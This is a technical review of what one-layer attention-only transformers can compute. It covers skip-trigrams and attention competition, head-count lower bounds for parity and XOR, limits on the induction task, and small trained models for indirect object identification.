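With an OV entry of 3, the head adds only 0.35 to the logit of "lambda" instead of 2.13. The direct path favors "frac" by 2, so "frac" is again about five times as probable as "lambda", even though the QK and OV entries for "lambda" have not changed. If the OV column of the strongly attended token contains only zeros, that token has no effect except to suppress the head's other skip-trigrams.

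Shlegeris imagined a use for such a switch. Suppose a head attends to the nouns in a news article and makes related nouns more likely. Its rules would be wrong in a Python program that contains the same words, so the head could attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it does. A list of its skip-trigrams would include all the noun rules but not show that they stop applying in Python files. Shlegeris did not claim that real models do this, but was unwilling to rule it out without evidence.

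Competition also determines how much repetition matters. Suppose a head attends only to copies of some token A and to a marker at the start of the text, and attention to the marker adds nothing to the head's output. If A has an attention score of 10 and the marker 0, a single A takes more than 99.99 percent of the attention, and further copies make almost no difference. If A scores 0 and the marker 5, one A gets 0.67 percent and two get 1.33 percent, so a second copy nearly doubles the effect. The skip-trigram "A … B C" is the same in both cases, even though repetition has different effects.

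### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot handle

Shlegeris's counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the last letter from the first three. The last letter is T when either the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, which makes it an exclusive-or (XOR).

Bigrams don't help, because the current letter is always Q. No single earlier letter helps either. Of the two strings that begin with A, one ends in T and the other in F, and the same split occurs for B, C and D.

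Adding up the evidence from both letters doesn't work either. Let $g(A)$ be the amount by which an earlier A raises the logit of T relative to that of F when the current letter is Q, and define $g$ in the same way for the other letters. Let $k$ be the direct path's contribution. The four strings require

$$\begin{aligned} g(A)+g(C)+k &> 0 & \qquad g(B)+g(D)+k &> 0\\ g(A)+g(D)+k &< 0 & \qquad g(B)+g(C)+k &< 0 \end{aligned}$$

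Adding the two inequalities in the top row gives $g(A)+g(B)+g(C)+g(D)+2k > 0$. Adding the two in the bottom row gives $g(A)+g(B)+g(C)+g(D)+2k < 0$, so no choice of numbers can satisfy all four inequalities.

Two attention heads can solve the task. Here are their attention scores from Q and the letters whose logits they raise:

| Letter attended to | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
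|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | nothing | 5 | nothing |
| B | 5 | nothing | −5 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −5 | nothing | −5 | nothing |

After "ACQ", head 1 puts 99 percent of its attention on C and raises T, while head 2 puts 99 percent on A and has almost no effect. After "BCQ", head 1 attends to B instead of C, and head 2 raises F. Shlegeris used scores of 100,000 to put nearly all of each head's attention on one token, but scores of 5 are enough.

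These tables would mislead anyone who read skip-trigrams from them. C raises T in one head and F in the other, with the same score in both, so the two rules seem to cancel. A and B, which determine whether the answer is T or F, raise nothing in either head.

Longer rules, with two earlier tokens instead of one, would handle the four strings. But Shlegeris points out that for rules of any fixed length, a layer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something those rules can't.

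### Olah's reply and the dispute about data

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the 2021 paper, welcomed the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams. Olah compared attention scores to binding affinity between proteins, which is a sensible way to describe them as long as one remembers that a protein that binds strongly can block one that binds weakly. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but hadn't realized that competition could produce behavior like this. The 2021 paper mentions in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the tokens so far, but gives the point little emphasis.

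Shlegeris and Olah therefore agree about what the layer computes but disagree about what it takes to understand it. Shlegeris considers a parameter understandable only if one can tell its role without studying the other parameters or the data. The scores in the table above fail this test, since B's score of 5 matters only because C and D score 0. Shlegeris concluded that interpretability research should accept that a model's internals depend on its input data, and work with that fact.

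Olah was more worried about explanations that hold only for particular data. A central question for safety is how a model behaves on unusual inputs, and an explanation fitted to a narrow set of texts may fail on them. Olah had once studied how language models do arithmetic by running them only on arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns emerged, but they did not hold on the full range of training text, where the same components often did mainly other things. In the protein analogy, a table of binding affinities can predict what happens in any mixture. A list of which proteins block which in practice is simpler, but it may be wrong for an unusual mixture. Olah suggested that researchers could derive such a list from the table once they know which molecules occur together.

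As Olah says, a one-layer model's weights determine its output on every possible text. But choosing which entries matter requires knowing which tokens appear in the same text. Elhage and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to normalize QK scores.

There is little evidence on how much competition matters in models trained on ordinary text. Participants in a Redwood research program looked into it. Shlegeris summarized their results without giving figures, saying that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe the model "somewhat but not excellently".

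A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculates that Anthropic's researchers at first missed the exact two-head solution to their toy task in 2023 because they, too, were thinking of the layer as a set of skip-trigrams. This is plausible, since the solution depends on competition for attention.

### What one head can decide

In 2026 several groups proved precise limits on what one layer can compute with a given number of heads. The basic setting resembles Shlegeris's example. The input is $n$ bits followed by a fixed query token, which serves as Q. The model has one attention layer and no MLP, and a linear readout at the query token outputs yes if a weighted sum of the layer's output passes a threshold. The vectors can have any dimension and the numbers any precision.

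A bit $x_i$ is either 0 or 1, so any quantity that depends only on that bit has the form $p + q x_i$. This applies to the exponential of a position's attention score, and to that exponential multiplied by what the head reads there. Softmax divides the sum of the products by the sum of the exponentials. As Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) show in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, each head therefore contributes a ratio of two affine functions, which are weighted sums plus a constant:

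$$\frac{N(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{b + \sum_i A_i x_i}{d + \sum_i C_i x_i}$$

The denominator is a sum of exponentials, so it is always positive.

With one head, the answer is yes when $c + N/D > 0$, where the constant $c$ includes the threshold and all other terms that don't depend on the input. Multiplying by $D$ doesn't change the sign, so the condition becomes $cD + N > 0$. The left side is again a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits. One head can therefore compute only linear threshold functions, which test whether a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold.

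It can also compute all of them, because for any weighted vote $\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$, some head can produce the vote divided by $1 + \sum_i x_i$, which has the same sign as the vote.

AND, OR and majority are all linear threshold functions. The blog post *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR* gives a construction for two bits in which a head attends to ones and writes a positive value, so its output grows with the number of ones. A low threshold on this output computes OR, and a higher one computes AND. XOR is true only when exactly one bit is 1, so no single threshold on this output can compute it. No other choice of weights works either, because XOR leads to the same four contradictory inequalities as Shlegeris's strings.

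### The same votes, but different probabilities

The LaTeX example shows how this result can be consistent with Shlegeris's remark that even a single head can go beyond skip-trigrams, although the two seem to conflict.

The "lambda" logit minus the "frac" logit, multiplied by the sum of the exponentials, is a sum with one term per position. Each term is the position's exponential times the gap between the two logits if that position had all the attention. That gap is $3 - 2 = 1$ for the "lambda" position, because the OV entry adds 3 to the "lambda" logit and the direct path favors "frac" by 2. For every other position it is −2. In the original text, the "lambda" position contributes 7.39 and the other three contribute −2 each, so the total is 1.39 and "lambda" has the higher logit. When the score of one of the other three positions rises to 4, that position contributes −109, and "frac" has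 the higher logit.

So a token that seemed to switch off the "lambda" rule can equally well be described as adding 109 votes for "frac" whether or not "lambda" is in the text, which a skip-trigram could also do. The multiplication works for all out tokens at once because they share a denominator. Therefore, for a fixed current token, a one-head model always ranks the next tokens in an order that some sum of skip-trigrams could also produce, provided the skip-trigram weights can depend on position if the attention does.

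Even when skip-trigrams could reproduce the layer's ranking of tokens, they can't always reproduce its probabilities, and this affects the loss. With "lambda" in the text, the strongly attended token changes the gap between the logits of "lambda" and "frac" from 0.13 to −1.65. If an ordinary token with a score of 0 replaces "lambda", the gap is −2 with or without the strongly attended token. A skip-trigram with a fixed weight can't change the gap by 1.79 in one text and by nothing in another.

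### Parity and the number of heads

Two heads generally have different denominators, so no single multiplication turns their sum into a vote of individual bits. Multiplying by all $H$ denominators gives

$$P(x) = c\prod_h D_h(x) + \sum_h N_h(x) \prod_{g\neq h} D_g(x)$$

This is a polynomial of degree at most $H$ with the same sign as the original score. Each of its terms involves at most $H$ bits, so a layer with two heads can weigh pairs of bits, as XOR requires, and a layer with 12 heads can weigh groups of up to 12.

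The number of heads that a function requires is its head complexity. The standard test case is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. For two bits, parity is XOR. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, give a short proof that fewer than $n$ heads can't compute the parity of $n$ bits:

1. Take $P(x)$ for each of the $2^n$ inputs, reverse its sign if the input has an odd number of ones, and add up the results.
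2. With fewer than $n$ heads, every term of $P$ leaves out at least one bit. Flipping that bit doesn't change the term but does change whether the number of ones is odd, so the inputs cancel in pairs. The total is 0.
3. If the layer computed parity, $P$ would be positive for every odd input and zero or negative for every even one. After the sign reversals, nothing in the sum would be positive and every odd input would contribute a negative amount. The total could not be 0.

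The proof holds for vectors of any size and numbers of any precision, so increasing either cannot make up for a missing head.

Two heads are enough to compute XOR. In the construction from *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR*, one head attends more to zeros and the other attends more to ones. Suppose that each head gives a score of 1 to its own bit value and 0 to everything else, including the query. For the inputs 01 and 10, each head places 0.58 of its attention on its one matching bit, for a total of 1.15 across the two heads. For 00 and 11, one head places 0.84 of its attention on two matching bits and the other has no match, so the total is 0.84. A threshold of 1 separates the two cases. The totals differ because two identical bits share one head's attention, so together they get less than twice what one would get alone.

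For longer strings, Rajaraman and colleagues give head $j$ the denominator $c + j$, where $c$ is now the number of ones in the input. Each head can add any multiple of $1/(c+j)$ to the score. With a constant, $n$ heads provide $n+1$ adjustable numbers. Since $c$ has $n+1$ possible values, from 0 to $n$, these are enough to make the score alternate between negative and positive as $c$ increases. Parity of $n$ bits therefore needs exactly $n$ heads.

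Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, and Viswanathan and colleagues independently found the exact number of heads needed for every function that depends only on how many ones are in the input. This number equals the number of times the function's output changes as the count of ones goes from 0 to $n$. Majority changes once and needs one head, while "exactly two ones" changes twice in strings of three or more bits and needs two. Viswanathan and colleagues' model has a position signal and Hsu and Xu's doesn't, so position information doesn't reduce the number of heads these functions need.

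For other functions, the degree of the polynomial gives only a lower bound. Viswanathan and colleagues found an example with ten bits in two groups of five. Replace each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1, and call the resulting numbers $s_i$ in one group and $t_i$ in the other. The answer is yes when

$$\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j t_j\Big) - 3\sum_i s_i t_i > 0$$

This polynomial has degree 2, but two heads can't compute the function. A general polynomial of degree 2 can give each pair of bits its own weight. With two heads, all the pair weights must come from products of just four affine functions, the two numerators and the two denominators.

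Tasks that don't look like arithmetic can also contain XOR. *Two (narrow) heads are better than (an arbitrarily wide) one* (2026) studies a task in which the input contains two items and a selector, followed by a fixed query token. The model must output the first item if the selector is 1 and the second if it is 2. The answer is "red" for "red blue 1" and "blue red 2", and "blue" for "blue red 1" and "red blue 2". The order of the items and the selector combine exactly as in XOR, so one head fails at any width, while two narrow heads succeed.

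Hsu and Xu point out that one head may be enough if the model can answer at the selector rather than at a later token. The selector is then the current token, so the head can attend to different positions depending on the selector's value. Rajaraman and colleagues also apply their proof to a multi-step version of the induction task.

### Enough heads for any function

One layer with $2^n$ heads can compute every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. Rajaraman and colleagues use the fact that any such function is a weighted sum of products of bits. For example, XOR is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. They assign one head to each product.

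The head for $x_1x_2$ should respond only when both bits are 1. In that case, it can attend to the query token, which supplies its output. If either bit is 0, nearly all the attention goes to that 0 instead, which supplies no output, so the head switches off. Shlegeris imagined the same kind of switch for Python keywords.

Most functions need nearly that many heads. The behavior of $k$ heads on $n$ bits depends on only about $4kn$ numbers, however wide the model is. Rajaraman and colleagues use a classical bound on the signs of polynomials to show that $k$ heads can therefore compute at most $2^{O(kn^2)}$ different functions. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions of $n$ bits, so almost all of them need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. For 20 bits, $2^n$ is about a million and $2^n/n^2$ is about 2,600, though the lower bound includes an unspecified constant factor. The proof doesn't give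 an example of a hard function, and finding a natural family that needs exponentially many heads is still an open problem.

Viswanathan and colleagues used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to derive their results. They gave it a precise statement of the problem, told it to try several proof strategies, and did not give it web access. In about nine and a half hours, without further human input, it produced the ratio formula, the lower bound from the polynomial's degree, and the exact count for functions of the number of ones. In a separate session, the researchers asked it for a function that needs more heads than the lower bound from its degree. It first found one with 128 bits and, after further requests, the one with ten. It also wrote formal versions of the proofs, which the proof checker Lean verified, and the researchers checked that the formal statements matched the intended claims.

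### Stronger readouts and ordinary text

The exact head count for parity depends on the readout being linear. An MLP after the attention layer can make up for missing heads, and a single head with an MLP can compute XOR. Hsu and Xu measure this trade-off for readouts that test the sign of a polynomial. For parity, the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial must be at least $n$, and any such combination works. With 12 heads and 48 bits, the smallest degree that works is 4. In an earlier note, *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, Hsu (2026) allowed the readout to be a ratio of polynomials and proved that the product of heads and degree must be at least $n/4$. Hsu also extended the result to MLPs. If an MLP has a fixed number of layers and separates yes from no by a reasonable margin, then either its width or the number of heads must grow with the length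 of the string.

A one-layer model whose size stays fixed will therefore fail at parity on long enough strings, although two layers are enough. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves the one-layer failure for transformers with an MLP by counting how many single-bit flips change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on $n$ bits, every flip changes the answer, so the average is $n$. For any fixed one-layer transformer, the average grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. Majority, which needs only one head, comes close to this limit, with an average of about 80 for strings of 10,000 bits.

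For some tasks, though not for parity, longer vectors can replace a second head. With a linear readout, one head can support finding either the smallest or the largest number in a list. Hsu and Xu show that one head needs much longer or more precise vectors to support both at once. For lists of 20,001 numbers between 1 and 100 million, the length of the value vectors times roughly the number of bits per entry must be at least 10,000. Two heads can support both tasks with vectors of length 148 and whole-number entries.

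These theorems are all about what a model can compute with some choice of weights, not what it will learn in training, and the exact head counts apply only if the model must give the right answer on every input. The theorems also assume that the model always answers at the same token. In ordinary text the current token varies, and a head's attention pattern can depend on it, just as a skip-trigram depends on its destination token. The same earlier tokens can therefore affect a one-head language model's predictions differently after "in" than after "at".

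The theorems also don't show how often predicting the next word requires anything like XOR. But Viswanathan and colleagues did draw their question from a trained model. In a one-layer transformer that had learned modular addition, a linear readout could barely recover parity from any single head's output, but recovered it almost perfectly from all the heads together. Parity is not a linear threshold function, so no single head could have made it fully recoverable by a linear readout.

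## Lower bounds: why one layer struggles to look up what followed an earlier token

At least one task that helps predict ordinary text does contain an XOR. A novel that mentions "Mr Dursley" on its first page will probably mention him again, so when the current token is "Mr", a good guess is whatever followed "Mr" last time. The induction task formalizes this by requiring the model to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. In the sequence a, b, a, c, a, b, the correct output is b at the third position, c at the fifth and a at the sixth. At the other three positions the current token is new, so there is nothing to look up.

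### What a token's embedding leaves out

To predict "Dursley" after the second "Mr", a head would have to attend to the earlier "Dursley" and copy it. In a one-layer model, the attention score depends only on the current token, the source token and their two positions, so it would be the same if "Aunt" had come before "Dursley" instead of "Mr". The model can learn links between particular tokens during training, as it does for names split into two tokens, but the induction task requires a rule that works for any pair.

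Position doesn't rescue a single head, as four short texts show:

| Text so far | Correct next token |
|---|---|
| Mr Dursley, Dr Potter, Mr | Dursley |
| Mr Potter, Dr Dursley, Mr | Potter |
| Dr Dursley, Mr Potter, Mr | Potter |
| Dr Potter, Mr Dursley, Mr | Dursley |

Swapping the two titles changes the answer, and so does swapping the two names, but doing both leaves it unchanged. The answer therefore depends on the XOR of the two swaps. Each position depends on at most one swap, so the earlier proof for XOR applies, and one head with a linear readout fails at any width.

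Two heads can handle these four texts. One attends to the first name unless "Dr" comes just before it, in which case the head attends to "Dr" instead. The other does the same for the second name. But this method uses one head for each place the name might be, so a text with a thousand such places would need a thousand heads.

### How two layers solve it

The induction heads of two-layer models avoid this problem because the first layer has already supplied the missing information:

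1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. The position of "Dursley" now holds both "Dursley" and "preceded by Mr".
2. A head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "Mr", and compares it with the "preceded by" part of every earlier position. Only "Dursley" matches.
3. The same head's OV circuit copies the token at the matching position, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

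Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, give weights for an attention-only model that does this with one head per layer. The model's width is $3S+2$ for an alphabet of $S$ symbols, or 11 for three symbols. If the current token has occurred several times, the model averages over all the tokens that followed it instead of using only the most recent one. Averaging usually gives the better prediction when the text is random.

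Softmax can only approximate the first step, but large enough weights make the error negligible in a text of limited length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of methods for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, lists its version of the previous-token lookup only for idealized attention that picks out the top-scoring positions.

### The theorem and its proof

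Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer must be very large to solve the task on long inputs. Take a one-layer transformer with $h$ attention heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the induction task for inputs of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

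The symbol $\Omega(n)$ means that, for long inputs, the product is at least some fixed positive multiple of $n$.

The theorem covers models much more flexible than an attention-only transformer. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and the answer can be any function of the final vector, so adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't avoid the bound. A model has $p$ bits of precision if rounding the results of these functions and of the heads to $p$ bits never changes an answer.

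If the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols, two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed width, and precision proportional to $\log n$. Doubling the input length doubles the one-layer requirement but adds only a constant number of bits to the two-layer requirement.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $\ell$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ from 1 to $\ell$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name her $i$-th bit. She doesn't know $i$, so her message needs at least $\ell$ bits. If it had fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would be wrong about one of them when $i$ is a position where they differ.

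Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob can use it as follows:

1. They write an input of length $n = 2\ell + 1$ together. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a 0 before each of them, except that he puts "?" before the $i$-th. The last symbol is always "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob has 3, the input is 0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?.
2. At the last position, the transformer must find the earlier "?" and output the symbol after it, which is Alice's $i$-th bit.
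3. Each head's output at that position is a weighted average, which separates into Alice's part and Bob's:

$$\frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentials of the scores at Alice's positions, and $A$ is the sum of the values at those positions, each multiplied by the exponential of its score. $B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums over all the other positions. The query comes from "?" regardless of $i$, so Alice can compute $A$ and $Z_A$ by herself.

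4. For each head, Alice sends the average $A/Z_A$, which has $m$ entries, and the single number $\log Z_A$. Bob adds his own part, computes the head's output and runs the rest of the model.

For example, if one entry of Alice's average is 4 and $Z_A = 4$, and Bob has $B = 8$ and $Z_B = 4$, the head's output in that entry is $(4 \times 4 + 8)/(4 + 4) = 3$. The length of Alice's summary does not depend on how many symbols she has.

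Her whole message takes $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must have at least $\ell$ bits, so

$$hmp \;\ge\; \frac{\ell}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The argument fails at step 3 for a two-layer model. After a previous-token head runs, the vector at each of Alice's positions also contains the symbol Bob put before it, so she can no longer compute her part alone.

It also fails if the current token specifies the position to read. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* that one layer can look up the bit at a queried position in a string. In the game, the query would then depend on $i$, and Alice would have to prepare a separate summary for every possible $i$. One layer can therefore pick one item out of many if the item's own vector contains its address, but in the induction task the address is in the neighboring token.

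### Unlimited precision and repeated lookups

The proof depends on limited precision, since one number with unlimited digits could hold Alice's entire string. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) removes this assumption for a related task. The input lists the values of a function $\phi$, and the model has to output $\phi(\phi(1))$, which takes two lookups in a row. For a one-layer transformer to do this, either its width or the size of its output MLP must grow as a power of the input length.

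*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) extends the method by counting the different ways one part of a function's input can change the answers for the rest. When that number is large, a one-layer transformer needs a large width, many heads or a large output MLP to compute the function.

Rajaraman and colleagues used their parity proof to prove that a model with a linear readout and $k$ heads cannot solve the $(k+1)$-hop task, whatever its width or precision. The task is a repeated version of induction. For example, a 2-hop lookup finds the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token, then finds what followed the last occurrence of that token.

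The idea is to write a parity problem as a chain of lookups. For two bits $x_0$ and $x_1$, the input is one of these:

| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Input | Chain from the final "?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a, then 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b, then 1 |
| 1 | 0 | a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a, then 1 |
| 1 | 1 | a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b, then 0 |

The bit $x_1$ decides whether the first lookup leads to "a" or "b", and $x_0$ decides which digit follows each letter, so the second lookup ends at the parity of the two bits. Each further bit adds a block of four symbols to the input and a hop to the chain, and that hop either preserves the running parity or flips it. Each position still depends on at most one bit, so a model that solved the $(k+1)$-hop task with $k$ heads would also compute the parity of $k+1$ bits with $k$ heads, which is impossible.

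A 12-head layer therefore can't do 13 hops. This lower bound is probably far from tight, since the texts about Dursley and Potter already require two heads for a single hop. In the known constructions, the number of heads grows exponentially with the number of hops, and the minimum number needed is still unknown.

### Matching more than one token

Predicting text often requires matching more than one token. After "of the", what followed the last "of the" is a better guide than what followed the last "the". Researchers study this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones, called the order of the chain. A model that doesn't know the chain's probabilities in advance has to estimate them by finding every earlier occurrence of the current run of symbols and counting what came next.

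An attention-only model can do this with two layers if the first has one head for each token in the run. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues showed that three layers with one head each are enough for any order if the model also has MLPs and layer normalization. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers, again with one head each. The width is $6S+3$ for $S$ symbols, regardless of the order.

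In this construction, the first head averages the preceding tokens with weights in the ratio 3 : 9 : 27 and so on, with the largest weight on the oldest token. If the two tokens before a position are A and then B, the average is three quarters A and one quarter B, and swapping the tokens reverses the proportions. A single vector can therefore record the whole run of tokens in order.

The second head needs the same kind of average for the run that ends at the current token. An earlier construction used another head to compute this average, but here the MLP between the two attention layers computes it by removing the oldest token from the average and adding the current one. The second head then attends to the positions whose average points in the same direction.

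These results are about what weights can do. The 2025 paper's proof that training finds the solution covers only chains of order 1, in a simplified model with most of its parts fixed in advance. However, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues found in experiments that two-layer models with one head per layer could learn chains of order up to 4.

### What the bound permits at realistic sizes

The bound barely constrains the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues. With 12 heads, vectors of length 64 and 16 bits of precision, the product of the three is 12,288, six times the models' context of 2,048 tokens. The theorem's $m$ is the whole embedding dimension, 768, which raises the product to 147,456. Both comparisons are inexact because $\Omega(n)$ hides a constant.

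We can estimate the constant from the proof. Sanford and colleagues round each number in Alice's message to $3p$ bits, or 48 bits here. An input of 2,047 symbols contains 1,023 of Alice's bits. The theorem rules out a model only if her message would be shorter than the information it has to convey.

The table below gives the results of this test and two tighter versions. In the first tighter version, Alice sends 64 numbers per head instead of 768, because a head's values have only 64 entries before $W_O$ widens them and Bob can apply $W_O$ himself. The second also replaces each of Alice's bits with any of 50,000 tokens, which carries about 15.6 bits. The last row is a separate bound by Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues for matching the last three symbols. It has explicit constants and requires $2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/3$ for $H$ heads, width $d$ and length $T$.

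| Version of the bound | Model provides | Needed at about 2,048 tokens | Rules the model out beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated, $m = 768$ | 442,944 | 1,023 | 886,000 tokens |
| Values of length 64 | 37,440 | 1,023 | 75,000 tokens |
| Same, with 50,000 tokens | 37,440 | 16,000 | 4,800 tokens |
| Three-symbol match | 12,674 | 683 | 38,000 tokens |

None of these versions rules out a 12-head model at 2,048 tokens. The first three are stricter than they should be, because they leave out the digits before the binary point, which would make Alice's message longer. The relevant precision is what the model needs, which may be less than the 16 bits it stores, but the third row would still permit the model at 8 bits. For the three-symbol alphabet, the theorem would exclude only something like a single head with a width of 20 or less.

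### Capacity or learning?

The bound does not guarantee that a model it permits exists. To use the spare capacity, the heads would have to pack information about many neighboring pairs into a few averages, and the readout would have to unpack it. The theorem allows any readout, but an attention-only model has only a linear one, so its real limit could be much lower than the table suggests.

Results from trained models are consistent with these lower bounds. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers and found that induction heads never formed in the one-layer models. It measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th. This drop reached about 0.4 nats in models with more layers but stayed much smaller in one-layer models. Sanford and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bietti and others in which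 one-layer transformers were difficult to train on an induction task that two-layer transformers could learn.

One-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues tested the specific explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

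Here $\alpha$ is one trainable number per head, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key for "Dursley" can now include the key for "Mr", so a head can find "Dursley" by its predecessor and copy it in one step. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning.

The change adds almost no capacity, since the numbers of heads, dimensions and bits stay the same. It supplies only the information missing from the embedding, and it breaks step 3 of the proof because the scores at Alice's positions now depend on Bob's symbols. This is good evidence that small one-layer models lack induction because their keys don't contain the previous token, rather than because the models are too small or single layers are generally hard to train.

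The experiment doesn't show whether an unmodified 12-head model has some convoluted solution at 2,048 tokens that training fails to find. Settling that would require either constructing explicit weights or proving a sharper bound for linear readouts. There is also little training pressure toward such a solution, because an ordinary copying head can already make "Dursley" more likely after "Mr".

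## Controlled experiments: one-layer models trained on a single task

When a task is small enough, researchers can run a model on every possible input and check an explanation of its weights against all of its behavior. Two projects have done this with one-layer attention-only models. One model picks which of two names a text has not repeated, and the other finds the largest of several numbers.

### Names that appear once or twice

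Indirect object identification is the task of predicting "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari reduced it to five tokens: a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a middle marker. After "John Mary John" the model should predict "Mary", and after "John Mary Mary" it should predict "John". Six names give 30 ordered pairs, each with two versions, so there are only 60 sequences.

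The models have width 8, with no MLP or normalization. A one-head model assigned about 50 percent probability to each of the two names in the text. A two-head model was correct on every sequence. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without positional embeddings, its accuracy was about 70 percent.

Skip-trigrams that ignore position can't solve this task. The correct name appears once, the wrong one twice and the other four not at all. If the model treats all names alike, each appearance of a name changes its logit by a fixed amount relative to the other names' logits. If that amount is positive, the name that appears twice has the highest logit, and if it is negative, the absent names do. Treating the names differently doesn't help, because if a set of tables solved the task, averaging it over every relabeling of the names would give a set that also solves the task and treats the names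 alike.

Adhikari compares this result to Shlegeris's exclusive-or argument, but the comparison holds only for skip-trigrams that ignore position. If each name in the first two places raises its own logit by 2, and the name in the third place lowers its own by 1, then the right name gets 2, the wrong name gets 1 and absent names get 0. Using position does not help in Shlegeris's example, because each letter always occupies the same place.

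### What the two heads do

The first head divides its attention about equally between the first two places and copies both names. Its eigenvalue ratio is 1, the highest possible value. The second head's output points mostly in the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs gives

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

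and the wrong name cancels. The cancellation is only approximate in the trained model, because the second head's output also points partly in the direction of the sum.

It is less clear how the second head selects the correct name. In Adhikari's attention maps, it puts about half of its attention on the third position and most of the rest on the correct name, wherever that is. This can't happen in every text, because in a single layer the score from the middle marker to a position depends only on that position and the name there. "John Mary Mary" and "John Mary John" begin with the same two names, so the ratio of attention between the first two positions must be the same in both.

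Averaging over texts can produce the reported pattern anyway. Suppose that the exponential of the head's score is 100 for John and 1 for Mary, and ten times as much in the third place. Leaving out the markers, the attention weights are:

| Text | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mary John John | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

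The first name is the right answer in both texts. The head attends almost entirely to the right name in the first text and almost entirely to the wrong one in the second, so on average it seems to attend to the right name and the third place. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with one of Adhikari's tests, in which the second head attended mainly to the third place when every name had the same embedding.

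If the second head does rank names in this way, the position it attends to identifies the correct name. If it attends to one of the first two name positions, the higher-ranked name is correct. If it attends to the third, the higher-ranked name is the repeated one, so the other name is correct. The OV circuit can use this position because Adhikari's models add positional information to the residual stream.

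### One head is enough in principle

Adhikari concluded from the one-head failure that a single head can't both detect the right name and copy it. But a variant of the ranking idea solves the task with one head. Number the names from 1 to 6 and give name $n$ an attention score of $\ln n$, so that its exponential is $n$. Give both markers a score of 0. The OV circuit ignores the names and responds only to the place: either of the first two places adds $c$ to the logit of name number $c$, the third place subtracts $c$, and the start marker subtracts $c^2/2$. If the three places hold names $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, the logit of name $c$, multiplied by the sum of the exponentials, is

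$$(n_1 + n_2 - n_3)\,c - \tfrac12 c^2$$

The third name repeats one of the first two, so $n_1 + n_2 - n_3$ is the number of the correct name, and the expression is largest when $c$ equals that number. For example, if the three names are 2, 5 and 5, the values for names 1 to 6 are 1.5, 2, 1.5, 0, −2.5 and −6. Larger OV weights would bring the predicted probability of the correct name as close to 1 as we like.

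The one-head model's 50 percent accuracy therefore reflects training rather than a limit on what one head can compute. A head whose OV circuit reads only tokens, like those of Elhage and colleagues, would fail. It would have to copy names to score them above absent ones, but copying from the third place would also raise the repeated name's score. The head cannot meet both conditions this creates, because the first place would have to outweigh the second and third together in one version of the task, and the second would have to outweigh the first and third together in the other.

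### How far the name experiment reaches

Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model learned a rule it could apply to a new pair of names. The model has more than 400 weights, several for each sequence. The template also always puts the repeated name in the third position, so the model never has to find the repetition, which is much of the difficulty in a real sentence.

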